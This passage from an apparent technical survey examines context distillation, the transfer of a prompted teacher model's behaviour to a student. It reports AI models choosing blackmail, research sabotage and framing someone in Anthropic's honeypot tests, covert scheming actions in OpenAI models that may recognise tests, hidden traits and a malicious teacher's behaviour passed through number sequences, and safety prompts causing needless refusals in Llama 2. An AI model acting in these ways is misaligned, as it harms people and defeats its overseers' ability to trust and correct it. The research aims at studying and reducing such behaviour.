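The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers the team trained. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when it trained only the last three. Training the last layers could therefore produce strong unsafe behaviour on medical questions with less spread to other domains. The agreeable persona spread almost completely to every domain, whichever layers the team trained.

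The experiment did not use context distillation, since no model had a context to imitate and the loss used only written answers. Every answer also showed the trait, whereas a prompted teacher would show it on only some questions, which might teach the student when the trait applies. The team never mixed domains in training, so the experiment can't show whether mixing them makes a trait spread further.

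The same method of measurement can also be used to compare losses. A single graph could show each student's rate of the trait in new domains against its rate in the training domain, for students trained by distribution matching and students trained on sampled text. If distribution matching produced more of the trait in new domains at the same training-domain rate, that would be evidence of broader transfer. A higher rate in new domains isn't enough on its own, because the student may have learned the trait more strongly everywhere.

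### Near the test and far from it

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training prompts close to a test with prompts far from it. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional scenarios, which they call honeypots. In these scenarios, the model works as an agent and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

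First they generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then switched to context distillation with sampled text, generating new responses with an added system prompt and removing that prompt before training. The best system prompt told the model to consider its role carefully, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and it lowered the rate to about 3%.

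The responses avoided the harmful option in both datasets, so the difference came from how the model reasoned about the choice. It discussed its ethical obligations more when it had the system prompt. Results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so dataset size doesn't explain the gap. This is good evidence that sampled text can carry more of a context's influence than the chosen action alone does.

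The second kind of training prompt was much further from the test. A user facing an ethical dilemma asked Claude for advice, and Claude had no tools and faced no threat to its goals. The model's system prompt contained a safety section of Anthropic's constitution when it wrote its response. A new instance of Claude then read the response alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response.

| Training data | Context distillation? | Tokens | Harmful choices |
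|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered responses | No | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, system prompt removed | Yes | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | Yes | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice, system prompt removed, no rewriting | Yes | not stated | 19% |
| Advice, rewritten responses | In part | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the rewritten advice matched training on the largest honeypot dataset on the honeypot test, using one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, a difference the honeypot test didn't show. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots nearly eliminated the failures it targeted but didn't reduce misalignment on held-out audits like this one.

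The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts' distance from the test, because rewriting the responses made such a large difference. Without rewriting, the advice data amounted to plain context distillation on distant prompts, and the harmful rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. Plain context distillation on honeypots had reached 3%, although with a different system prompt and probably far more text. The experiment didn't test honeypot prompts with rewritten responses. If those also did well on the audit, the rewritten responses would explain the good result, rather than the distance.

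Rewriting is related to context distillation. The editor had part of the constitution in its context and the student didn't, so the student was trained on text that the constitution had shaped. But the editor was revising an existing answer to agree more closely with the constitution, so its text isn't what a prompted teacher would have generated in reply to the user. The student also wasn't trained on a teacher's probabilities.

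The rest of *Teaching Claude Why* is further from context distillation. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The method was ordinary training on text, followed by training on general conversations. Askell and colleagues had warned early on that a model trained on a text learns to expect similar texts. This experiment complicates that warning, because training on descriptions of good behaviour did change the models' behaviour.

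Another experiment used reinforcement learning on harmful requests. It kept the users' requests the same but added unneeded tools and more varied system prompts, and performance on the honeypots improved faster. This is fairly direct evidence that varying the text around a request helps. It fits the earlier finding that characters trained in chat grew weaker when the model had to write an email.

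### Number, variety and source

The experiment that most cleanly separates the variety of prompts from the quantity of training data uses math problems. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) kept the number of written solutions at about 64,000 and varied the number of problems from 500, with 128 solutions each, to 16,000, with four each. Average accuracy on five tests barely changed for any of the four student models. The teacher had no special context.

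On-policy distillation can need even fewer training prompts. In one experiment by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, a student trained on a single problem scored 44.7% in mathematics, compared with 46.8% for one trained on 3,840 problems. Each student wrote 3,840 responses. With another pair of models, training on four problems from one collection gave the same score as training on 3,840 from another.

The source of the problems mattered much more than their number. Students trained on 48 difficult problems from DeepMath scored 42.8% in mathematics, while those trained on 48 school-level problems from GSM8K scored 31.1%. Extending the GSM8K training to roughly as many tokens as the DeepMath training closed little of the gap. In a further experiment, replacing four of the 48 GSM8K problems with DeepMath ones raised the score from 33.9% to 40.0%. Training on the four DeepMath problems alone also gave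 40.0%, so mixing the two sets had no apparent benefit.

The best source of prompts also depended on the teacher. When the teacher had been trained on mathematics, mathematics problems gave a better mathematics score than coding problems, 46.5% against 30.9%. When it had been trained on coding, coding problems gave the better score, 34.1% against 24.8%, even though the test was still mathematics. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that distillation worked better with problems, and even problem templates, from the teacher's own training. A prompted teacher has no separate training data, and the nearest equivalent is the set of situations in which the context changes what it does.

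Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a few simple prompts suffice for changes that appear almost everywhere, while behaviour that depends on the situation needs prompts that bring it out. A teacher's careful working can appear in its answer to any mathematics problem, but its answer to a history question won't show how it acts when it is unclear whether it should delete a folder. These results therefore don't show that four prompts would be enough to distil a character.

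The evidence on dispositions only partly separates these factors. Kutasov and colleagues controlled for quantity when they compared system prompts, but not when they compared honeypots with advice. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the distance between training and test, but always trained on a single domain. Eyuboglu and colleagues varied the queries while holding the amount of training fixed, but they tested knowledge rather than dispositions.

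A direct test would change only the prompts and keep the context, the prompted teacher and the loss the same. One student might train on history questions, a second on coding tasks and a third on a mixture, with all three tested on held-out file management tasks. The three training sets should match in total $d(x)$ as well as in number of tokens, so that each student receives about the same amount of information about the context. Matching tokens alone wouldn't ensure this, because the context may change a history answer far more than a page of code.

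## Measurements inside the student and tests that restore the context

Two students can give the same answers for different reasons, and more test questions won't always reveal the difference. Some researchers therefore compare a student's internal activations with those of its prompted teacher, or check its token probabilities for a trait that rarely shows in its text. Others put the context back in the student's prompt, which should barely change its behavior if it has absorbed the context.

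### A system prompt as a single direction

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token and add to it at every layer. This running total is called the residual stream. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system prompt works mainly by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, and whether training teaches the student to add that vector on its own. Teachers given a system prompt wrote number sequences, and the students, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, trained on the sampled text of 10,000 of them.

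They computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_\theta(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request to continue some numbers, $h_0$ is the original model's residual stream, and $h_\theta$ is the student's. The system prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$ contains a declared trait, such as a love of cats, and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ contains none. The teacher's vector is therefore the average shift that the system prompt causes, and the student's is the average shift that training causes.

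The cosine similarity between the two shifts (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. It stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with the neutral prompt. Some of the match could come from something all the traits share, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average over traits. Each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and had almost no similarity to the other teachers' vectors.

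The traits went beyond favourite animals. One teacher's system prompt included a love of haiku, and a student trained on that teacher's numbers answered "Tell me about a river" with a three-line poem. Another student, whose teacher had played a pirate, introduced itself as Captain Jack. These are selected examples, but they show a way of speaking on open questions, which is closer to a persona than a one-word preference.

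### Adding and removing the vectors

Similar vectors might still be a by-product of training with no effect on behaviour. To find out, Blank and colleagues added and removed each vector in turn:

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Add it to the original model in place of the system prompt, then train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the trait |
| Teacher's | Remove it while the prompted teacher writes the numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
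| Student's | Add it to the original model, without any training | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Student's | Reset the student to the original model's value along this direction | More than half of the trait disappears |

The pattern was similar when the teachers wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text instead of writing numbers. It also held for a fine-tuned teacher, where removing the student's vector reduced the preference by more than 80%.

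This is causal evidence, which is stronger than a similarity score. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it still leaves part of the student's behaviour unexplained, since up to half of the trait survived the removal in the main experiment. They also used different layers and strengths for different tests, so the results show that one vector can account for much of the behaviour when the experimenter chooses the layer and strength well.

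Another of their measurements suggests that a single vector misses most of the system prompt's influence on the teacher's numbers. The original model predicts those numbers better with the cat prompt in context. Adding the teacher's vector at one token position, without the prompt, achieved about 32% of that improvement. The rest of the prompt's influence must have come through other positions or in a form that one vector doesn't capture.

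### Where the account breaks down

Some contexts didn't transfer at all. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen and found that the preferences that transferred were mostly those where adding the teacher's vector made the original model name the animal (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never had this effect, and no student acquired the preference. A developer could run this check before training with little compute. Failing it would matter less in ordinary context distillation, though, where the responses can show the trait openly.

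A conditional context is harder to reproduce with a fixed vector than a favourite animal is. The instruction "If you are not sure of an answer, say so" should greatly change an answer about a village church but barely change one about the capital of France. A fixed vector adds the same thing in both cases. Unless later layers combine it with the model's own signal of uncertainty, the student will hedge on every answer.

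Whether the students acquired the preference also depended on the training method. In three models, they did not acquire it when Blank and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of a small adapter. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer the preference, even when it reached the same training loss as Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates by the usual size of its gradients. Their explanation is that the gradient has a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector, which a few parameters with very large gradients outweigh unless the updates are rescaled.

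This requirement may not hold in general. Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Tang and colleagues' small models needed neither an adapter nor Adam.

When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activations also moved in those directions, but no recognisable trait appeared. A student can therefore come to resemble its teacher internally without acquiring a disposition.

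Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. They compared prompted and steered teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers showed a sharp peak in similarity to the steering vector at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no peak, although their preference for the animal grew at least as much.

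Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may shift the model differently from an instruction to love cats. But that wouldn't explain their other result, from freezing the model and training only a single vector on the teacher's numbers. This worked better than training an adapter when the teacher was steered, but failed to transfer the trait reliably when the teacher was prompted. They applied the vector at only one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues applied theirs at every layer in several tests, and the two studies used mostly different models.

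The safest conclusion about context distillation is that one direction can account for much of a simple prompted trait in some models. Experiments with steered teachers probably make the learned change look simpler than it is when the teacher is prompted.

### Internal evidence on the loss

Few of these studies varied the loss. Zhao and Zhong, who prompted teachers to love one of 30 colours, cities, animals or trees, provide the nearest thing to a comparison. They added each system prompt's vector to the original model and recorded how much it raised the probability of every answer in the group. They then correlated this pattern with what students actually learned from the teacher's numbers:

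| Traits | Sampled-text training | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Animals | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Trees | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Students trained to match probabilities reproduced the system prompt's internal effect more closely than students trained on sampled text, especially for cities. But the distribution-matching loss covered only the first number of each reply, which comes directly after the position where Zhao and Zhong measured the vector. Sampled-text training also covered the later numbers, where the prompt's effect may have differed. This difference in positions could explain the gap, and the evidence is correlational.

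They also put two favourite colours in one system prompt. When the two colours' vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, the student ended up above a control student on one colour and below it on the other in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the vectors were aligned. A system prompt that asks for several qualities, such as candour and warmth, might likewise pass on one at the expense of another.

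### The tokens that carry the signal

The teacher's trait affects only some of the tokens it writes. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to a sparse set of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. In a list of numbers, a teacher biased toward cats and one biased toward owls might agree on nearly every digit, but at one position the first would write 7 and the second 3. According to Nief and colleagues, masking these tokens during training eliminates subliminal learning.

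This fits the earlier result that Lazaridis and colleagues' student learned its new name only from tokens the context had made more likely. It is also a theoretical reason to prefer distribution matching, because sampled text adds noise even at the many positions where the context makes no difference.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the signal from individual responses to the finished student. They used prompted teachers and sampled-text training, and scored each response $r$ to a training prompt $x$ by its preference gap:

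$$G(x,r) = \log P(r\mid s_{\text{trait}},x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,x)$$

where the $s_k$ are $K$ neutral system prompts. The gap of a single response can be negative. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, it is a mean of KL divergences and can't be.

A response's gap barely predicted what one training step on that response did to the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap predicted its student's movement towards the trait, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group removes much of the noise, so some increase in correlation was expected. The result is still consistent with a weak push towards the trait that adds up over many responses. If so, a developer can't find the trait by inspecting responses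 one at a time.

A further test added a penalty whenever the student moved too far in the trait's direction, as measured from the log-probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. For students trained on a malicious teacher's numbers, the penalty cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the number task.

The learned change is also tied to specific tokens in the student's input. Nief and colleagues switched their students' adapters on and off at individual tokens. Most of the animal preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except at that word. When the system prompt was empty, the change was located at the formatting markers that surround every message.

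Yet when they copied the resulting activations into an unmodified model with a different system prompt, that model showed the preference too. So the student had learned a direction with a fairly general effect, but a few familiar tokens triggered it. A similarity score averaged over training prompts would not reveal this dependence on the trigger tokens, because those prompts always contain them.

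### A preference that shows in the probabilities first

A student's token probabilities can reveal a trait before its open-ended text does. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, implanted preferences by on-policy context distillation, with Llama 3.2 3B as both prompted teacher and student. One context was "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl", and another did the same for the soft drink Fanta. The student continued sequences of digits, and the loss at each token was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

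$$\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

They had first tried training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs and found on-policy training "substantially more sample-efficient" at implanting the preference. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence for training on student-written text.

During training, the student first began to name the target, owls, when asked about favourites, and later began to mention owls in answers to unrelated questions. Talaei and colleagues took a checkpoint from between these two points and treated it as a model with a hidden bias. In terms of context distillation, it may simply have been a faithful student. The context covered only questions about favourites, so mentioning owls in other answers would have been a sign of overgeneralisation.

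Even on unrelated text, this checkpoint's probabilities differed slightly from the original model's. To bring out the difference, Talaei and colleagues trained a Cartridge, the small set of stored vectors that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to replace a document. They placed one with 16 positions in front of the frozen original model and trained it with the forward KL to imitate the checkpoint on 5,000 general instructions. For comparison, they also made copies with a LoRA adapter and by training a full model. An automated auditor, told only to look for some hidden preference, then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions:

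| Model | Auditor identified owls | Auditor identified Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with the preference | 37% | 33% |
| Copy in a Cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Copy in a LoRA adapter | 10% | 47% |
| Copy in a full model | 17% | 47% |

Talaei and colleagues attribute this to the Cartridge's limited capacity. The difference between the two models' logits contained a strong, regular component that favoured owls and a diffuse remainder that masked it. The eight largest components held 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total variation, so a small adapter would learn the preference and miss most of the rest. As this explanation predicts, the preference was strongest with 16 positions and weaker with fewer or more.

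Small size can't be the whole explanation, because a LoRA adapter of the lowest possible rank raised detection of Fanta only to 37%. A Cartridge also has the same form as the stored keys and values of a system prompt, so it may rebuild something close to the original context. The wording of the context didn't matter much, since the auditor still identified the preference in 29 of 30 sessions when the context described an owl in 272 tokens without naming it.

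The preference also persisted through unrelated training. One owl checkpoint named owls in 94% of its answers about favourite animals before further reinforcement learning on school mathematics and in 92% afterwards, while its mathematics score rose from 68.5% to 78.5%. Such persistence is a useful sign that the context has been stored in the parameters, but it is little evidence of how broadly the context affects behaviour, since the preference was still for a single word.

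### Giving the context back

All these measurements are of the student without its context. In *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues distilled contexts on-policy from prompted teachers in 14 set-ups and then gave each student its context again. The contexts included medical and hate-speech system prompts like those in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, hints for two grid games, and general advice on solving mathematics problems.

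Before training, a medical system prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the student scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. In nine of the 14 set-ups, the student's accuracy or win rate was lower with the context than without it. Wang and colleagues count eight of these as degradation, because they also require that the context overturn many answers that were correct without it. The drop was 9.5 to 18.2 points in four of the nine set-ups and about two points or less in the other five, which is too small to distinguish from noise with a single training run.

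The cause lies in what the loss leaves out. With $C$ as the context, on-policy distillation minimises

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid C,x)\big)\big]$$

This expression does not include the student's behaviour with the context, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid C,x)$. Training still changes that behaviour, because the student uses the same parameters with and without the context, but nothing constrains the change. The forward KL also omits it.

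The church example shows one way this can go wrong. The system prompt "If you are not sure of an answer, say so" lowered the probability of "1874" from 70% to 10%, and a perfect student gives it 10% without the prompt. If adding the prompt shifts the student's logits by the same amount again, the probability falls to about 0.5%. The findings on steering vectors make this plausible, since a student that has learned to add the prompt's vector would get it a second time from the prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their results.

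Their main measure, harm, is the share of questions the student answers correctly without the context but gets wrong with it, out of all those it answers correctly without it. Some harm is unrelated to absorption. For Qwen3 8B, the medical system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which had made almost no difference before training. When it was restored, the student still got 3.7% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong. Chance adds more harm in the games, because each student played each game once with random sampling. In one set-up of the navigation game FrozenLake, harm was 41.2%, but the student won only 52.6% of games with the context, so harm would have been about 47% if its results with and without the context were unrelated.

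### Anchoring the student to itself

Wang and colleagues' remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a term that pulls the student's behaviour with the context towards its behaviour without it:

$$L = L_{\text{distil}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid C,x)\big)\big]$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the first distribution as fixed, so this term can't pull the student's context-free behaviour away from the teacher. The weight $\beta$ was usually 0.5. The method reuses responses the student already wrote and needs one more pass through the network per step.

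A more obvious solution would be to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the context. At zero loss, the student would answer the same way in both cases. In one test, accuracy with the context fell to about 66% after ten steps, then slowly recovered. Wang and colleagues point out that the student's answers with and without the context can both be fairly close to the teacher's but far from each other, for example when each set concentrates on a different way of answering.

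The anchoring term also limits how much the context can change the student's success rate. Let $A_x$ be an event such as answering question $x$ correctly. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds differences in probability by a KL divergence, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big|p_\theta(A_x\mid C,x) - p_\theta(A_x\mid x)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid C,x)\big)\big]}$$

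If the average divergence over whole responses is 0.02 nats, the success rate on a question changes by at most 10 percentage points on average. The bound weakens quickly as responses get longer. A divergence of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens, which allows a change of almost 32 points. The bound also covers only questions like those in training.

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups, by 7.2 points on average over all of them. These four show the range, with each pair giving the score without and then with the context:

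| Set-up | Ordinary distillation | Harm | With anchoring | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.8 / 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7 / 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Sokoban, smaller student | 51.0 / 32.8 | 35.7 | 52.6 / 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 / 63.8 | 11.8 | 62.5 / 61.8 | 7.6 |
| FrozenLake, smaller student | 73.4 / 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 | 13.3 |

In the last row, the student had absorbed only part of the context and still benefited from reading it. Anchoring removed that benefit and added only 1.1 points when the context was absent. The other exception was Qwen3 8B on mathematics, where harm rose from 7.1% to 7.5%.

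The same problem limits what the test can prove about absorption. A student that completely ignored the context would behave the same when the context was restored, whether or not it had learned anything from it. The internal measurement has this weakness too. On 16 Sokoban games, the anchored student's activations with and without the context had a cosine similarity above about 0.997 at every layer, which shows that the student had stopped reacting to the context. To show that the student had absorbed the context, Wang and colleagues would have had to compare those activations with the prompted teacher's.

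Anchoring might also teach a student to disregard system prompts in general, though one result is mildly reassuring. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on the medical prompt, anchoring preserved its accuracy at recognising hate speech, with and without a context, better than ordinary distillation did. But every test in the study scored answers or games. For a context that asks for candour, an equivalent test would restore the prompt, count how often the student expresses doubt on questions it can answer and on those it can't, and compare the counts with the prompted teacher's.

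## What developers use in practice

Developers who have built a safety policy into a released model have mostly trained it on sampled text. They match probabilities more often when merging several specialised models into one, although Cursor matches a prompted teacher's probabilities. Many of the reasons developers give concern cost, training stability or the ease of checking the data, so they don't establish which method best transfers a disposition.

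### Safety prompts in Llama 2

Meta used context distillation on Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), with the same model as teacher and student. Annotators had written adversarial prompts to draw out unsafe answers, and Meta added a short context, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before each prompt. Meta then trained the model on its own responses with the context removed from the prompts. The aim was to improve responses to hard prompts quickly, then refine them with reinforcement learning.

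The context sometimes made answers worse. It could cause needless refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. Even there, if the model's original answer was already good, the new one could be vague, because the model gave the context too much weight and fell back on generic concerns. Meta therefore scored both answers with its safety reward model, which it had trained on human preferences, and kept the new answer only if it scored higher. This method can still let vague answers through, because they are usually safe.

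Answer templates matched to the type of risk raised safety scores more than the generic context did. The annotators had labelled each prompt by type of risk, so Meta could add the matching template. For misinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim first and then add evidence.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta ran all the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt, which it later released as the default. Meta's results therefore don't show how safe the student was without that prompt.

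### OpenAI's safety specifications

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, including o1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, it puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt and samples the model's reasoning and answer.
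3. A reward model that can read the specification filters the responses.
4. OpenAI removes the specification and fine-tunes the model on the remaining responses.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model supplying the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 are context distillation with sampled text. The student learns the behaviour, and because the reasoning it trains on refers to the specification, it also learns to recall and apply the rules. The context changes from prompt to prompt, but as in *SIEVE*, the request itself determines which rules apply.

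OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that it generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety training.

OpenAI later used deliberative alignment to teach versions of o3 and o4-mini a specification against scheming (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

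*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 kept the fine-tuning stage. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, but GPT-5 could also give a partial answer that left out dangerous detail. In reinforcement learning, the reward became the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so an unsafe answer received no reward, however helpful it was.

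*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), an outside study, applied the method to open models, using reasoning models to teach non-reasoning models of similar or smaller size. It attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is right, training on sampled text can add a new way of reasoning about safety without fully replacing the old tendencies.

OpenAI's methods may soon change. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and OpenAI is exploring training methods to help them internalise it.

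### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic also used its work on honeypots and ethical advice to train released models. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models trained on the synthetic honeypots, and that Anthropic has used the techniques in their study for every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. They mostly experimented with supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many versions of a dataset more easily, and they report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

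The researchers also trained the model on well-behaved responses that followed a harmful context, which told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This lowered misalignment more than training on the same kind of response without that context. As in the recontextualisation experiments, the model learned to behave well despite an instruction that encouraged the opposite.

### Hints in Composer 2.5

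Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model to match a prompted teacher's probabilities. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little information about any one bad decision. Cursor therefore picks a message that the model could have written better and inserts a short hint before it.

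In Cursor's example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while reinforcement learning continues over the whole session. Cursor doesn't say which direction of the KL it uses.

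Because the hints vary, the student can learn only what it could have worked out from its own input. A hint that lists tools probably meets this condition, since a coding agent normally has such a list in its context, but a hint that reveals where a bug is would not. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, which are closer to dispositions, but reports no separate results for them.

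### Specialised teachers

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community survey of released models, describes Composer 2.5 as learning from a teacher that is the same model with a hint in its context. Most of the other recent on-policy examples use fine-tuned teachers. A developer trains separate copies of a model with reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics and coding, then distils them into one student on text that the student generates. The survey lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra as using this approach. The popularity of on-policy distillation is therefore only indirect evidence about prompted teachers.

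DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms this for its model. DeepSeek had more than ten teachers score the student's text and used the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary as the loss. An estimate that uses only the sampled token takes less compute, but DeepSeek rejected it because its noisy gradients often made training unstable. Thinking Machines and Kirkby and O'Neill both trained successfully with that estimate, so it doesn't always cause instability, though merging so many teachers may make instability more likely.

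### Thinking Machines' recipes

Thinking Machines Lab publishes instructions for both approaches. Its *Prompt Distillation* describes training on sampled text with a prompted teacher, and its *Tutorial 406* works through a small example. The context in the example is a set of rules, about 245 words long, for identifying the language of a text. Given the rules, Qwen3.5-4B correctly labelled 10 of 12 sentences in 12 languages, but mistook Turkish for English and Urdu for Arabic. After ten training steps on these labels, the student correctly labelled 10 of 12 new sentences without the rules and made the same two mistakes.

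The tutorial concludes that the student learned a general mapping and copied the teacher's errors. Both conclusions are plausible, but the tutorial doesn't test the original model without the rules. That model may already have recognised most of the languages and confused the same pairs, in which case training taught it little more than the answer format. The teacher also always gave its most likely label, so the student couldn't learn whether the teacher had assigned English a probability near 1 for the Turkish sentence or one only slightly higher than another label's. The full recipe uses 2,100 sentences.

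In its on-policy distillation work, Thinking Machines used teachers without a special context. One student had already trained on 400,000 reasoning examples and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend, Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% with teacher-written examples would take about 2 million of them. This would take 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them. The larger figure includes the computation needed to sample from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. In context distillation the teacher is usually the same size as the student, so the reduction in computation would probably be smaller.

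Another experiment used distillation to restore instruction-following ability that a model had lost in training. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%.

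A developer could try the same repair after distilling a character, but it might remove the character too. The original model doesn't have the new trait, so the two models would often respond differently to general chat prompts. A student distilled to express doubt, for example, would learn to stop doing so wherever the original model sounded confident.

### Access and tokenizers

Some developers can't see the teacher's probabilities, so they can't choose the loss and have to train on sampled text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 only as sources of text, without access to their parameters, logits or hidden reasoning. A developer in this position also couldn't fully copy deliberative alignment, because that method trains on the reasoning.

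Thinking Machines' interface returns the teacher's log-probability for each token in a text the developer supplies. This is enough to train on-policy with the reverse KL, but not to compute the forward KL over the whole vocabulary.

Different tokenizers create another obstacle. If the teacher treats "1874" as one token and the student splits it into "18" and "74", their probabilities don't refer to the same choices. Training on sampled text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can retokenize the text. However, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions KDFlow, a system that supports distillation across tokenizers.

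Neither problem arises when a developer has the model's parameters and uses the same model as teacher and student. They matter when the developer wants to use a stronger teacher from another company, as Maiya and colleagues did with GLM 4.5 Air.

### Storing a million tokens

Storage depends on how much of each distribution the developer keeps. Suppose a token's number in the vocabulary takes 4 bytes and a probability takes 2. For the vocabulary, take the roughly 150,000 tokens that *KL for a KL* (2026) gives for Qwen3:

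| Stored for each position | Bytes per position | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 4 | 4 MB |
| 32 most likely tokens with probabilities | 32 × (4 + 2) = 192 | 192 MB |
| Full vocabulary | 150,000 × 2 = 300,000 | 300 GB |

Storing values for the full vocabulary doesn't require token IDs because the order is always the same. For a dataset of 29 million tokens, the size of Anthropic's smaller honeypot set, the totals would be 116 MB, 5.6 GB and 8.7 TB.

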